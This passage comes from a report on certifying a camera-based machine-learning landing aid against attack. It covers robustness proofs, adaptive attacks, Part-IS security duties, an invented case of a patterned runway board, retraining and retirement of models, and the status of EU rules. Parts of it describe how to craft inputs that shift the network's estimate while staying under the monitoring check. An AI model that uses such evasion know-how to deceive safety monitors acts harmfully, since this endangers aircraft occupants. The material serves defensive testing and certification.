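The proof considers the worst possible network with the same *p*. This is a network that divides "runway" from "no runway" with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Before the attack, the centre of the noisy copies is Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations inside the "runway" region. The attack moves it ‖*r*‖₂/*σ* standard deviations towards the boundary. No other network can lose more, so after the attack the probability of "runway" is:

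*p*′ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖*r*‖₂/*σ*)

"Runway" remains the majority answer as long as *p*′ is above one half, which is certain if ‖*r*‖₂ is smaller than the radius:

*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

When there are more than two possible answers, *R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)), where *p*A and *p*B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, *σ* is 0.25, and the network answers "runway" for all of 10,000 noisy copies. The developer cannot conclude that *p* is exactly 1, but can be 99.9% confident that it is at least 0.001^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.9993. Φ⁻¹ of this figure is about 3.20, so:

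*R* ≈ 0.25 × 3.20 = 0.80

This radius is small for a large image. To stay within it, an attacker who changes all 786,432 values equally must change each by less than 0.0009, about a quarter of one brightness level. Turning a single value from black to white is a change of 1, which is already outside the radius. Turning an 18-by-18-pixel board from black to white is a change of √972 ≈ 31, about 39 times the radius.

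The guarantee applies to the majority answer, not to the original network, so the aircraft would have to process many noisy copies of each frame. At 20 frames a second, 10,000 copies would require running the network 200,000 times a second. Using 100 copies would reduce this to 2,000, but the radius would be at most about 0.38. Strong noise can also hide a distant runway. For outputs such as corner positions, *Detection as Regression* (Chiang and colleagues, 2020) takes the median of the predictions and calculates how far an attacker could move it.

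The table shows what the two guarantees cover for the landing aid.

| Condition | Formal verification | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Slight change to every pixel | Covered within the stated limit, around the images checked | Covered if the total change is within the radius |
| Printed board | Covered only if a separate proof allows any content in that part of the image | Normally too large to cover |
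| Fog or snow | Covered only if engineers can express its effect as a formula | Normally too large to cover |
| False GPS or ILS signal | Not covered by a proof about the camera network | Not covered |
| Error introduced by conversion | Covered only if the proof is about the converted model and includes rounding | Covered only if the developer runs the trials on the converted model |

Boards need a different proof. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) have a classifier vote on many narrow strips of an image. If the image has 512 overlapping strips, each 20 pixels wide, a board 18 pixels wide can touch at most 18 + 20 − 1 = 37 of them. If "runway" wins by 300 votes to 212, switching 37 votes reduces its lead from 88 to 14, so "runway" still wins whatever someone prints on the board. This method could protect a check that a runway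 is present, but a strip 20 pixels wide may contain too little of the runway to locate its corners.

### What EASA's research project found

Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) between 2022 and 2024 to find practical ways to meet EASA's hardest learning assurance objectives. They used three aviation cases: a system that transcribes air traffic control speech, one that finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and ACAS Xu.

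The MLEAP Consortium grouped evaluation methods into three kinds. Empirical methods include field trials and expert judgement, statistical methods measure performance on large data sets, and formal methods use proofs. The consortium assessed in advance how well each would suit different purposes:

| Purpose | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training algorithm | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable, as the algorithm is probably too large |
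| Stability of the trained or converted model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Robustness in corner cases | Possible for very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Possible in combination with statistical methods |
| Use on large problems | Needs people | Possible by sampling | Possible locally |

The consortium recommends combining methods, because statistical tests can sample only a tiny part of the possible inputs and formal tools can prove only limited claims about a large network. Most formal tools were still academic, though a few industrial products were beginning to appear. Empirical methods alone might suit low-criticality applications.

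The damage detector was stable under a small disturbance to at least one image, but it was not robust to ordinary changes in lighting and focus. Numalis used its own tool, Saimple, to calculate how far a small disturbance could move the detector's outputs. According to the MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024), the confidence for one dent stayed between 0.99727 and 0.99728, which the presenters considered stable. But when the researchers blurred the photographs or changed their brightness, performance fell significantly on one class of dent and by less on another.

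For speech, the researchers altered the speed of recordings and examined how noise affected different accents. They concluded that testing one disturbance, such as speaking rate, was not enough to assess robustness. More realistic tests would need outside data, which could have its own biases, and more human judgement.

In a smaller experiment with photographs of clothing, adding slightly rotated copies to the training set made the network more stable against small rotations and shifts but had little effect on its robustness to random noise. Training against one kind of change therefore gave little protection against another, even though nobody chose the changes to cause harm.

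These results support using the methods for LM-11 to LM-13, but they are weaker evidence about attacks because no adversary chose the blur, brightness, speed and noise disturbances. Numalis also has a commercial interest in formal tools, so an applicant should look for results from other groups before relying on one product. The MLEAP Consortium suggests measuring stability at each training image and checking the labels of outliers. This might reveal some poisoned labels as well as honest mistakes, but the developer would need to test it with deliberately altered labels.

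### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence can pass a fixed test by disrupting the attack software without making the network harder to fool. For example, the four-pixel classifier from earlier gives the image (0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4) a score of 0.3, and a positive score means "runway". Suppose the developer adds a defence that rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1. A very small change to a pixel now usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero, a standard gradient attack has no direction to follow, and the test report shows that the attack failed.

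An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it while calculating the direction of the change. As before, this gives (0.54, 0.36, 0.44, 0.46). The classifier then rounds the image to (0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5), and the score is:

0.5 − 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.3

Without the defence, the same attack lowered the score only to −0.06. The rounding blocked the standard attack and made the adapted one more effective.

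Published defences have often failed against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on hiding or distorting the gradient, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reported defeating 13 more defences, whose developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Developers find it hard to attack their own work well, so there is good reason to have someone else do it.

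The testers should attack everything that stands between the camera and the display. For the landing aid, let *t* be the aircraft's true height above or below the path, *c* the camera's estimate and *i* the ILS reading. The testers look for the pattern that solves this problem:

maximise |*c* − *t*|, subject to |*c* − *i*| ≤ 7.5 metres

The comparison would almost always catch a pattern that shifts *c* by 15 metres, however impressive that shift looks in a test of the network alone. A 6-metre shift is more dangerous because it usually passes the comparison. If the unit has other monitors, the testers add each one as a further condition.

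Some results suggest that an attack is too weak to be a fair test. An attacker who may change every pixel without limit should always succeed, since they can replace the whole image. If the attack still fails, the attack software probably has a fault. The test is also suspect if random changes work better than a gradient attack, or if the team without the model's weights does better than the team with them.

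The developer should also plot the largest undetected error against the effort put into the attack. If that error is 3 metres after 100 search steps, 5 metres after 1,000 and 6.5 metres after 10,000, the test ended while the attack was still improving. If it stays at 5 metres from 1,000 steps to 100,000, and several different attacks reach the same limit, the result is more convincing.

### What a certification file could claim

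Today's methods cannot provide the evidence that the highest assurance levels would need. The table combines the levels EASA will initially accept with a judgement about which claims an applicant could support, so it is not a list of EASA's requirements.

| Assurance level | Accepted at first? | Claims the evidence could support |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne A and B; ground SWAL 1, AL 1 and AL 2 | No | None that would gain approval, even with a formal proof |
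| Airborne C; ground SWAL 2 and AL 3 | Airborne only | For a small network with numerical inputs, proof of selected properties over the whole input range. For a camera network, measured stability across the ODD, proofs around selected images, and the results of adaptive attacks on the complete system |
| Ground SWAL 3 and AL 4 | Yes | Similar claims to airborne C, with attacks suited to the ground system |
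| Airborne D; ground SWAL 4 and AL 5 | Yes | Statistical results across the ODD and the results of a red-team exercise, with local proofs where they are practical |

A low assurance level does not make an attack harder, so the developer of a level D system still needs to test it against attackers who know how it works.

The landing aid's developer could not, at any level, support the claim that its network is "resistant to adversarial attack", because that would include every pattern anyone might ever print. The developer could support a more limited claim if other parts of the aircraft reduce the network's required level to C. With invented results, that claim might read: "Testers who had the weights and the monitoring software attacked version 3.3 on the aircraft's computer for 50 working days. Above 300 feet, the largest undetected height error they caused was 5 metres, which the safety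 assessment classes as Minor. They used printed boards up to 5 metres wide, by day, at runways with a working ILS. This claim does not cover larger boards, projected images at night, or an attack on the camera and the ILS together."

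## What must continue in service, through updates and at retirement?

Approval covers one version of the landing aid, tested against attacks that its testers knew about. An aircraft may carry the aid for 20 or 30 years, during which attackers acquire better tools, airlines replace laptops and staff, and the developer issues new versions. Several organisations therefore have to keep the protections effective throughout that time, and since February 2026 EU law has required most of them to do so systematically.

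### Who has to manage security risks

The law, known as Part-IS, consists of two European Commission regulations. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1645* (2022) mainly covers organisations that design and build aircraft and parts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203* (2023) covers most of those that operate and maintain them, as well as the authorities that oversee both groups.

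| | Delegated regulation | Implementing regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 16 October 2025 | 22 February 2026 |
| Organisations | Design and production organisations, aerodrome operators, apron management services | Air operators, maintenance and airworthiness management organisations, air traffic and navigation services, training organisations, simulator operators, aeromedical centres, drone traffic services |
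| Main exemptions | Firms that design or build only ELA2 aircraft, a light category | Firms that operate only ELA2 aircraft, or only small single-engine aircraft on local daytime flights; firms that work only under the light-aircraft maintenance rules |

According to Papageorgiou (2026) in *Part-IS is now fully applicable*, Part-IS also covers firms that design or produce air traffic equipment once a separate regulation on them becomes applicable. A later amendment adds ground handling companies, and EASA's December 2025 revision of the consolidated rules includes them.

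The exemptions matter for the landing aid because its first customers fly light aircraft. A private owner does not need an air operator's organisation, and the local workshop may work only under the light-aircraft rules. If the aid goes wrong on such an aircraft, its developer may be the only party with duties under Part-IS, and would have to arrange to collect the logs itself. A small airline that carries passengers between airports has its own duties under Part-IS.

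### What the management system has to do

*EASA's New Cyber and Data Risk Rule for Operators in Europe* (Mumford, 2026) describes Part-IS as a management system rule, not a new requirement for avionics. Each organisation must run an information security management system (ISMS), a set of policies, procedures and responsibilities for finding and dealing with security risks that could affect aviation safety. A senior manager must have the authority to fund it. The organisation can scale the ISMS to the complexity of its work and merge it with its existing safety management system. It can avoid most of the requirements only if it shows its regulator, through a documented risk assessment, that its activities pose no such risk to itself or others.

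The ISMS covers the product as well as the office network. EASA's *FAQ n.139296* describes an aircraft certified against security requirements as an important element for an operator to include in its ISMS. The operator adds its own controls to the procedures that came with the certified product. According to EASA, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, the usual proof of good information security, earns credit only if the organisation's risk management includes aviation safety. An organisation that set up its ISMS to protect customer records may never have considered what happens when a weights file changes.

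Part-IS's strict rule on contractors applies only to those that perform information security management, such as a firm that monitors the network for intruders. Their work must comply with the regulation, under the organisation's oversight, and the authority must be able to inspect them. The rule does not cover the company that labels the landing aid's images. The developer must still identify its connection with that company as a possible source of risk, and must require the company to report security events if it could expose the developer to a safety risk. The developer has to write any further controls, such as audits of the labelling records, into the contract.

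Developers' assumptions about operators are a long-standing weakness that authorities can help address. Under the European Commission's amendments to the certification rules, an authority that oversees design organisations reviews the connections and shared risks each has identified. If two organisations describe the same connection differently, the authority raises the difference with both. For example, the landing aid's developer might assume that airlines keep maintenance laptops off the internet, while an airline assumes that the signature check makes this unnecessary.

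### Detecting and reporting an attack

Part-IS requires organisations to set a performance baseline and a recovery time in advance. They must then detect departures from the baseline, contain an attack, control how the affected equipment fails, and return it to a safe state within the recovery time. For the landing aid, an airline might define the safe state as guidance switched off and pilots informed, and allow one hour to reach it.

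An organisation must report any incident or vulnerability that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety. It notifies its authority as soon as it knows about the problem, sends a full report within 72 hours except in exceptional circumstances, and follows up once it has identified how it will recover and prevent a repeat. If the problem affects an aircraft or its equipment, the organisation also sends these reports to the holder of the design approval. The authority can then order immediate measures, and EASA passes relevant information to other countries.

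The European Commission defines an incident as an event that harms the security of network and information systems. A printed board beside a runway could deceive a landing aid's camera without harming any network, so this definition raises the same difficulty as the word "electronic" in the certification rules. The landing aid's sensitivity to the board is easier to classify as a vulnerability, because that term covers weaknesses in a system's design, but only if exploiting the weakness would breach the organisation's security policy. An airline can resolve this by making its policy cover deceptive inputs. The separate EU rules on reporting safety occurrences may require a report in any case.

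Two provisions in EASA's concept paper add AI-specific guidance. One of them, ORG-02, covers the continuing assessment of AI security risks. It sets out what an organisation should include in the risk assessment that Part-IS already requires, such as altered training, validation and test data. The concept paper is not binding, but Part-IS is, and an organisation that ignored poisoned data could struggle to show that it had identified its risks as Part-IS requires.

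The internal reporting scheme in Part-IS collects events from the organisation and its contractors. ORG-05 widens this range, with EASA suggesting a process through which suppliers, end users, distributors and other third parties can report potential vulnerabilities, risks or bias in an AI system. For the landing aid, this could be a public address for reports, a promise to reply within a few days, and an engineer with the authority to pass credible reports to the security team. A private pilot who saw the marks drift off the runway corners could then report it. So could a researcher who had fooled a second-hand unit, provided the developer also made clear that it would not sue people who report in good faith.

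### Software loads, keys and logs

Continuing airworthiness means keeping an aircraft safe to fly after approval. ED-204A/DO-355A provides guidance on the security side of this work, including software loading, maintenance equipment, digital certificates and the operator's security programme. ED-206 and its American counterpart, DO-392, cover the management of security events. The developer also gives the operator instructions specific to its product, such as how to check a package before loading it and what to do if the check fails.

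The landing aid accepts only packages signed with the developer's secret key, so the developer needs to protect that key for as long as any unit flies. It can keep the key in a hardware module without a network connection and require two people to use it. The developer also needs a plan in case the key is stolen. A unit with only one verification key can't distinguish a thief's package from a genuine one, and the developer can't use the stolen key to send a trustworthy replacement. The developer can solve this problem by installing a second verification key in every unit at the factory and holding the matching secret key in reserve. After a theft, it uses the reserve key to sign an order cancelling the stolen one. Each aircraft remains exposed until technicians load the order at its next maintenance visit.

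If the unit rejects signatures from expired certificates, it may reject a genuine repair on an aircraft that has been in storage for years, but if it ignores expiry dates, a stolen key works until someone cancels it. For a unit that rarely connects to a network, cancelling keys explicitly is probably safer than relying on a clock.

Logs have to include camera images, but storing all of them is impractical. Each uncompressed image takes up 786,432 bytes, so 20 images a second for a 90-second approach come to about 1.4 gigabytes. Saving images only when the monitors detect a disagreement would leave no images of an attack that gets past them. Saving one image a second on every approach takes about 71 megabytes and keeps some evidence of attacks, whether or not the monitors detect them. Under SA-02, the applicant identifies the data to record for continuing safety assessment, and EASA wants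 their integrity protected. The landing aid can sign each log when the flight ends, so that an intruder on the maintenance laptop cannot edit it unnoticed.

### From an odd log entry to a corrected model

Suppose a small airline uses version 3.3 of the landing aid on passenger flights. The case and its figures are invented. The airline's software counts how often the aid withdraws its guidance because the camera and the instrument landing system (ILS) disagree. Without an attack this happens on about one approach in 370. At one airport it happens on three of the month's 20 approaches. There are 1,140 ways to choose three approaches out of 20, so the chance of this happening by luck is about:

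1,140 × (1/370)³ ≈ 0.00002

The software raises an alert. An analyst first looks for ordinary causes, but other aircraft have reported no ILS problems. The fingerprint of the installed weights matches the approved version, so nobody has replaced the file. The saved images then show a large patterned board beside the runway, which appeared partway through the month.

Eleven of the 20 approaches took place after the board went up. The aid withdrew its guidance on three of them, or 27%, which is the rate expected if the board shifts the camera's estimate by 6 metres. The other eight approaches are more worrying than the three that caused the alert, because on those eight the pilots probably received false guidance marked as valid. The analyst can confirm this from the one-image-a-second record.

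That afternoon the airline tells its pilots not to use the aid at this airport and asks the airport to remove the board. It notifies its authority and the developer without waiting to learn whether the board is an attack or an advertisement. It counts the 72 hours from the alert, although it could argue that it learned of the problem only when the analyst saw the images.

The developer reproduces the error on a workbench by showing the images to a unit with the same software. It searches the archived training images for similar boards with false labels and finds none, which makes poisoned labels an unlikely cause. Other boards could produce the same error at other airports, so the developer tells all operators to stop using the guidance below 500 feet. The error is new information about a risk, so operators covered by Part-IS must update their assessments.

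The case then follows the normal airworthiness process, which EASA sets out as collecting and analysing data, reporting and investigating a potential unsafe condition, and deciding what action is necessary and by when. If the condition is unsafe, EASA issues an airworthiness directive, which operators must obey. In this case, the directive makes the 500-foot restriction mandatory while the developer prepares a permanent repair. The airline sends its follow-up report in the second week because the duty to report arises once it has identified its actions, even if it has not finished them.

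The developer adds 2,000 images of boards to the training set, retrains the network and has testers attack it. Version 3.4 reaches the aircraft five months after the alert, and the restriction protects passengers in the meantime. The airline lifts the restriction on each aircraft only after technicians have checked the signature, loaded the package and confirmed the version on each unit. Faster retraining would have shortened the five months only slightly, since most of that time went on testing and approval.

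### Why a repair needs approval again

Retraining also changes how the model responds to images without boards. Suppose version 3.3 makes an unacceptable error on 40 of 10,000 test images, and version 3.4 on only 30. The developer might report that errors fell by a quarter. But the new version may have corrected 28 of the old errors and introduced 18 on images that the old version handled safely. If most of those 18 images show wet runways, retraining has reduced the risk on some approaches but increased it on approaches to wet runways. The developer should therefore compare the two versions image by image and investigate every new failure, as well as comparing the totals.

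EASA's concept paper gives some idea of how much work a change creates. It lists four ways of reusing an approved model and identifies which learning assurance objectives apply again. For the other objectives, the applicant can take credit from its earlier work. Objectives DM-08, LM-16 and IMP-12, which require a check of the verification work, apply to every change. The table summarises the main groups.

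| Change | Data (DM) | Learning (LM) | Implementation (IMP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, such as use at another airport | Nearly all | LM-04 to LM-16 | IMP-02 to IMP-12 |
| Application, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft | Nearly all | LM-01 to LM-16 | IMP-01 to IMP-12 |
| Development environment, such as a newer training library | DM-08 only | LM-01 to LM-16 | IMP-01 to IMP-12 |
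| Aircraft computer | DM-08 only | LM-16 only | IMP-01 to IMP-12 |

Retraining against a new attack fits none of the four. It adds data, repeats the training and converts the model again, so a developer should expect objectives from all three groups to apply. The table also leaves out the security objectives, so the developer has to reopen IS-01 to IS-03 without its guidance. The developer also needs to repeat earlier attacks, not only the one that prompted the retraining, because the new weights may have made an old attack work again.

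Under the row on the development environment, a security patch for a training library could count as a newer version, so a developer who installs it and then updates the model would have to revisit every learning and implementation objective. This gives developers a reason to put off patches. They can reduce the risk from delay by keeping the training computers isolated, recording the known weaknesses and installing the accumulated patches before the next planned retraining.

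Under the EU's certification rules, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness. All other changes are major. An approved design organisation may have the privilege of approving minor changes itself, while major ones generally go to EASA. The number of weights altered by retraining is a poor guide to its classification, because changing only a few may create a backdoor, while tiny changes to many may have no effect. EASA acknowledges that AI may need new classification criteria. Until they exist, it is prudent to treat any retraining of the landing aid's network as major unless the authority has agreed otherwise.

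The configuration records kept under CM-01 let the developer compare versions, but the developer also needs to know which version each aircraft carries. If 48 of 50 aircraft have version 3.4 and nobody can account for the other two, those two may still be flying with the vulnerability that version 3.4 fixes.

Updates create a conflict between security and safety. Once version 3.4 is aboard, the unit should reject version 3.3, or an attacker could reinstall the version with the known weakness. But if version 3.4 fails on wet runways, the airline will want the old model back. The developer can solve this by signing the old weights as version 3.5, with the 500-foot restriction built into the software. This gives operators a working fallback without allowing old packages to be installed in general.

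### Why the model does not learn in service

A model that learned from each flight might seem to solve the problem of slow updates. EASA does not accept such models for now, and the landing aid shows why this helps security. Suppose the aid stores a height correction and, after each approach, moves it 1% of the way towards whatever value would make the camera agree with GPS. An attacker near the aircraft's home airfield shifts the GPS height by 10 metres. After *n* approaches, the correction is wrong by:

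10 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) metres

The error in the correction reaches about 4 metres after 50 approaches and 6.3 metres after 100. No single approach moves the correction by more than 0.1 metres, so a check for sudden changes does not detect the attack. False GPS data affects a frozen model only while the transmitter is on, but a learning model retains the error after the attacker has left and applies it at every other airport.

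Learning would also defeat the signature check. After a few flights each aircraft would have different weights, none of which the developer had signed or tested. Neither the airline nor an investigator could tell legitimate learning from tampering by comparing fingerprints.

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration separates "learned" AI, which is trained before deployment, from "learning" AI, which adapts in operation and is assigned extra monitoring and safety evaluation. It adds that guidance for the operational phase remains vague or leaves the process to developers and operators. That criticism also applies to learned AI, because its surroundings change even though the model does not. SA-03 calls for the applicant to define metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods to check that its design assumptions still hold, but does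 not set the values, so the landing aid's developer has to justify its own, such as the number of withdrawn approaches that triggers an alert.

### When attacks become easier

The protection score of an attack reflects the effort the attack takes today. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported on AI systems that could complete multi-step attacks on simulated company networks. Until recently, it took a skilled person to carry out such attacks, which involve finding a way in, collecting passwords and moving from one computer to the next.

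The weights-file attack on the landing aid depends on the same skills. With the signature check in place, it had an illustrative score of 22: 9 for preparation, 5 for the window of opportunity and 8 for execution. If an AI system can do most of the work on the network, the developer might lower preparation to 7 and execution to 3. The total would then be 15, a moderate threat, and the risk would no longer be acceptable for a Hazardous condition, even though the landing aid had not changed.

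A developer should not copy the institute's results directly into its scores, because a simulation may be easier to attack than a real network, where staff can notice an intruder and disconnect machines. Some obstacles are also physical. An AI system cannot reach a signing key in an offline module or put up a board beside a runway without a person's help, though it could help that person design the board's pattern. The developer should lower the scores for steps that AI can perform and keep those for steps that need physical access. Doing so also shows where further protection would be most useful.

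Under Part-IS, the European Commission requires an organisation to review its assessment when its systems or connections change, when it learns from an incident, or when the knowledge behind the assessment changes. Credible evidence of more capable attackers counts as a change in that knowledge. Such evidence now appears several times a year, so a review every six months, as airlines already do for their ground systems, would also suit the landing aid's developer, with an earlier review after any major result.

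### Retiring a model

When the developer withdraws version 3.3, copies remain in units removed from aircraft, on maintenance laptops, on airline file servers, in backups and perhaps with contractors. An attacker could use any of these copies to design attacks on version 3.4 if the two versions are similar, which is likely when the developer trained the new version by starting from the old weights. The developer can measure the danger by designing, say, 100 attack patterns against the old network and trying them on the new one. If 60 still work, the old weights need the same protection as the current ones.

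The table gives one way to retire the model without losing the evidence that investigators may need.

| Item | What to do | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Units removed from aircraft | Erase the unit's decryption key, so that the stored weights become unreadable, and have a laboratory check a sample | Serial numbers and erasure records |
| Laptops and airline servers | Search for the package's fingerprint and delete every copy | Confirmation from each operator |
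| Signing keys and network accounts | Withdraw them as soon as no aircraft in service depends on them | The public verification key, which can still prove that an old package was genuine |
| Contractors' copies | Require deletion in the contract and audit some of them | Signed confirmations |
| Development copies and backups | Delete the duplicates | One encrypted master copy, stored offline |

Deleting the weights file from a unit does not reliably erase the weights, because flash memory often writes new data to a different place and leaves the old data readable for some time. Encrypting the weights from the start and destroying the key avoids this problem, but only if the unit never wrote an unencrypted copy to permanent storage.

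The developer cannot delete everything. Part-IS requires it to keep records of risks, protective measures and reported incidents for at least five years, and the certification rules require a design approval holder to keep the design data needed for continuing airworthiness. These duties can prevent the developer from destroying a dangerous file, but less often than it seems. The incident record for the patterned board needs the version number, fingerprint, images and analysis, but it doesn't need the weights. The design records need only one master copy, so the developer can delete the others.

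Five years is a minimum and may be too short. If version 3.8 still descends from version 3.3, the record of the board attack remains useful for testing it. The developer should keep the record as long as any related model is in service, and protect it because it could help someone repeat the attack. Once the last related model is out of service and the retention periods have ended, destroying the archive's encryption key makes every remaining copy unreadable, including overlooked backups.

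None of EASA's three security objectives mentions retirement. Objective ET-06 uses the phrase "end of life", but it concerns effects on the environment and human health. A developer could follow it by recycling the landing aid's circuit boards correctly and still leave readable model weights on them.

General guidance on AI security is ahead of aviation guidance on disposal. The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) devotes one of its 13 principles to the subject. Under this principle, a developer or operator that decommissions a model should securely delete the relevant data and configuration details, and involve the people responsible for the data. The principle also covers transferring a model or its training data to another owner. ETSI, a European standards body, based its baseline AI security standard, EN 304 223, on the same principles and treats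 end of life as a separate phase. The standard is easier to cite in a supplier contract, but the two documents hardly differ on what to delete. Neither was written for products that stay in service for decades under a duty to preserve design data, so the landing aid's developer would have to add a plan for retaining that data.

The transfer provision covers the sale or closure of the developer, which EASA's objectives leave open. A buyer might want the runway images but not want to support old units. Before the sale, the developer should agree who will hold the signing keys and the master archive, who will receive vulnerability reports, and who will tell operators if nobody is left to repair the model. If the developer finds no successor, operators need enough notice to disable the landing aid before the last person able to sign a correction leaves.

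## Which requirements bind developers now, and which are still drafts?

The security rules that bind aviation developers in October 2026 are general and do not mention attacks on machine learning. The texts that do cover poisoned data or deceptive inputs are voluntary, unfinished or addressed to lawmakers. The landing aid's developer therefore needs to know each text's legal force before relying on it.

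EASA publishes certification specifications, such as CS 25.1319, as non-binding texts. A specification becomes binding on the applicant once the authority includes it in the project's certification basis, the list of requirements that a particular product must meet. The table sorts the other main texts by status.

| Legal force | Texts in October 2026 | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | EU certification rules; Part-IS, unless the firm is exempt | Must comply |
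| Accepted means of compliance | AMC 20-42 | Can follow it or propose another method |
| Project-specific condition | Special conditions that EASA or the FAA sets for one product | Must comply on that project only |
| Draft | EASA's proposed AI specifications; two draft standards; the third issue of the concept paper | Has no duty to comply, and the text may change |
| Voluntary guidance | The second issue of the concept paper; the UK code of practice on AI security | Can use it to propose evidence |

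### How the AI Act reaches aviation

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is more specific about these attacks than any aviation rule. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five problems: poisoning of training data, poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

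Article 15 places no direct duty on the landing aid's developer. Under Article 2(2), only a few provisions of the Act apply to high-risk AI in products regulated by certain other EU laws, and Article 15 is not among those provisions. Those laws include the aviation Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law. The Act lists that regulation only in connection with unmanned aircraft, so a landing aid for piloted aircraft may not count as high-risk, in which case Article 15 would not apply either.

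The Act affects piloted aircraft through Article 108, which amended the Basic Regulation. When the European Commission adopts detailed rules for AI safety components in airworthiness, air traffic management or unmanned aircraft, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. This duty falls on the Commission, which has some freedom because it doesn't have to copy the requirements.

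The table compares the five problems in Article 15 with what aviation texts already cover.

| Problem in Article 15 | Concept paper (voluntary) | Binding aviation rules |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Named under IS-01 | General duty to assess risks under Part-IS |
| Poisoned pre-trained components | Not among the three kinds of attack suggested under IS-01 | The same general duty |
| Inputs designed to cause mistakes | Named under IS-01 as evasion | Certification rules if the attack is electronic; unclear for a printed board |
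| Attacks on confidentiality | Partly named, as oracle attacks | Part-IS, if the theft could affect safety |
| Flaws in the model | Learning assurance objectives | General safety requirements |

The second entry is the weakest because a developer who builds the landing aid on a downloaded network could follow IS-01's three suggestions without ever considering whether that network has a backdoor.

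In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The landing aid's developer had no duties under Article 15, so the delay removes none. The delay may reduce the pressure on EASA to finish the aviation rules quickly. Part-IS and the certification rules do not depend on the AI Act, so they still apply.

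### EASA's proposed specifications

EASA is preparing the aviation rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. Its terms of reference divide the task into four parts: a framework that responds to the AI Act, general means of compliance and guidance, changes to the rules for the domains in Article 108, and changes for other domains such as aerodromes.

The first result was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, in which EASA proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 15. The specifications would apply to data-driven systems at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA intends to add reinforcement learning and generative AI later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

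*How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on 120magl, a blog for drone pilots, describes some of the provisions. An organisation would have to define processes for meeting the specifications and document its compliance. It would grade each hazard from H1 (fatalities) to H5 (no impact), estimate its likelihood, and derive an assurance level between AL2 and AL6. The specifications would exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that learn in service.

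EASA told Halldale that it was initially limiting the criticality of AI systems and preventing continuous learning, which supports the blog's account of both exclusions. The exact criticality limit matters for the landing aid because the aid can contribute to Hazardous conditions. The concept paper excludes airborne items at level B, the level usually paired with Hazardous conditions, while the blog mentions only catastrophic conditions. If the blog is right, the specifications could be more permissive than the concept paper, but an applicant should not base plans on the blog's wording.

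The proposal's treatment of attacks is harder to reconcile with the AI Act. A month after the NPA appeared, EASA told the joint EUROCAE and RTCA committee that the proposed rules leave out cybersecurity. If that is right, the specifications meant to succeed the voluntary concept paper have no counterpart to its three objectives on attack, even though those specifications respond to a part of the Act that includes Article 15.

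EASA could defend this division of labour by arguing that a second set of security rules, inside the AI specifications, might conflict with the ones aviation already has. That argument works for a stolen signing key, which AMC 20-42 handles well, but not yet for poisoned labels, because the guidance that would cover them hasn't been written.

The terms of reference list the regulations that EASA intends to amend. The list includes the half of Part-IS for operators and maintenance organisations, but not the half for design organisations such as the landing aid's developer. The entry may be shorthand for both. If it isn't, an airline could face an explicit duty on AI security before the company that trained the network does.

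Even final AI specifications would bind the landing aid's developer only if the certification rules referred to them or EASA included them in the aid's certification basis. EASA told Halldale that a second NPA would link the general framework to existing aviation regulations.

The consultation on the first NPA closed in February 2026. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned the second NPA for the same year. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA still described the specifications as proposed and did not mention a decision to adopt them or a second NPA.

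Some comments could change the specifications considerably. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for aircraft and air traffic control if nobody can understand or track how they process their inputs. A strict version of this rule would exclude the landing aid's network, because nobody can tell from its weights how it will respond to a white square. EASA's approach is more favourable to such networks because it accepts other evidence of how they behave.

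EASA is also revising the concept paper, and says the draft third issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, in which the human may be remote or absent. The landing aid needs none of these additions. Its developer can base a proposal on the second issue, which is final and is the basis for the rulemaking task, and use the draft to see what EASA might ask for next.

### The industry standard and the missing attacks

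Aviation regulators usually rely on industry standards for technical detail. For machine learning, the standard will be ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of EUROCAE (WG-114) and SAE International (G-34) has worked on the subject since 2019. The standard describes how to develop a machine-learning constituent, from requirements and data through training to the aircraft's computer, where existing software and hardware standards apply.

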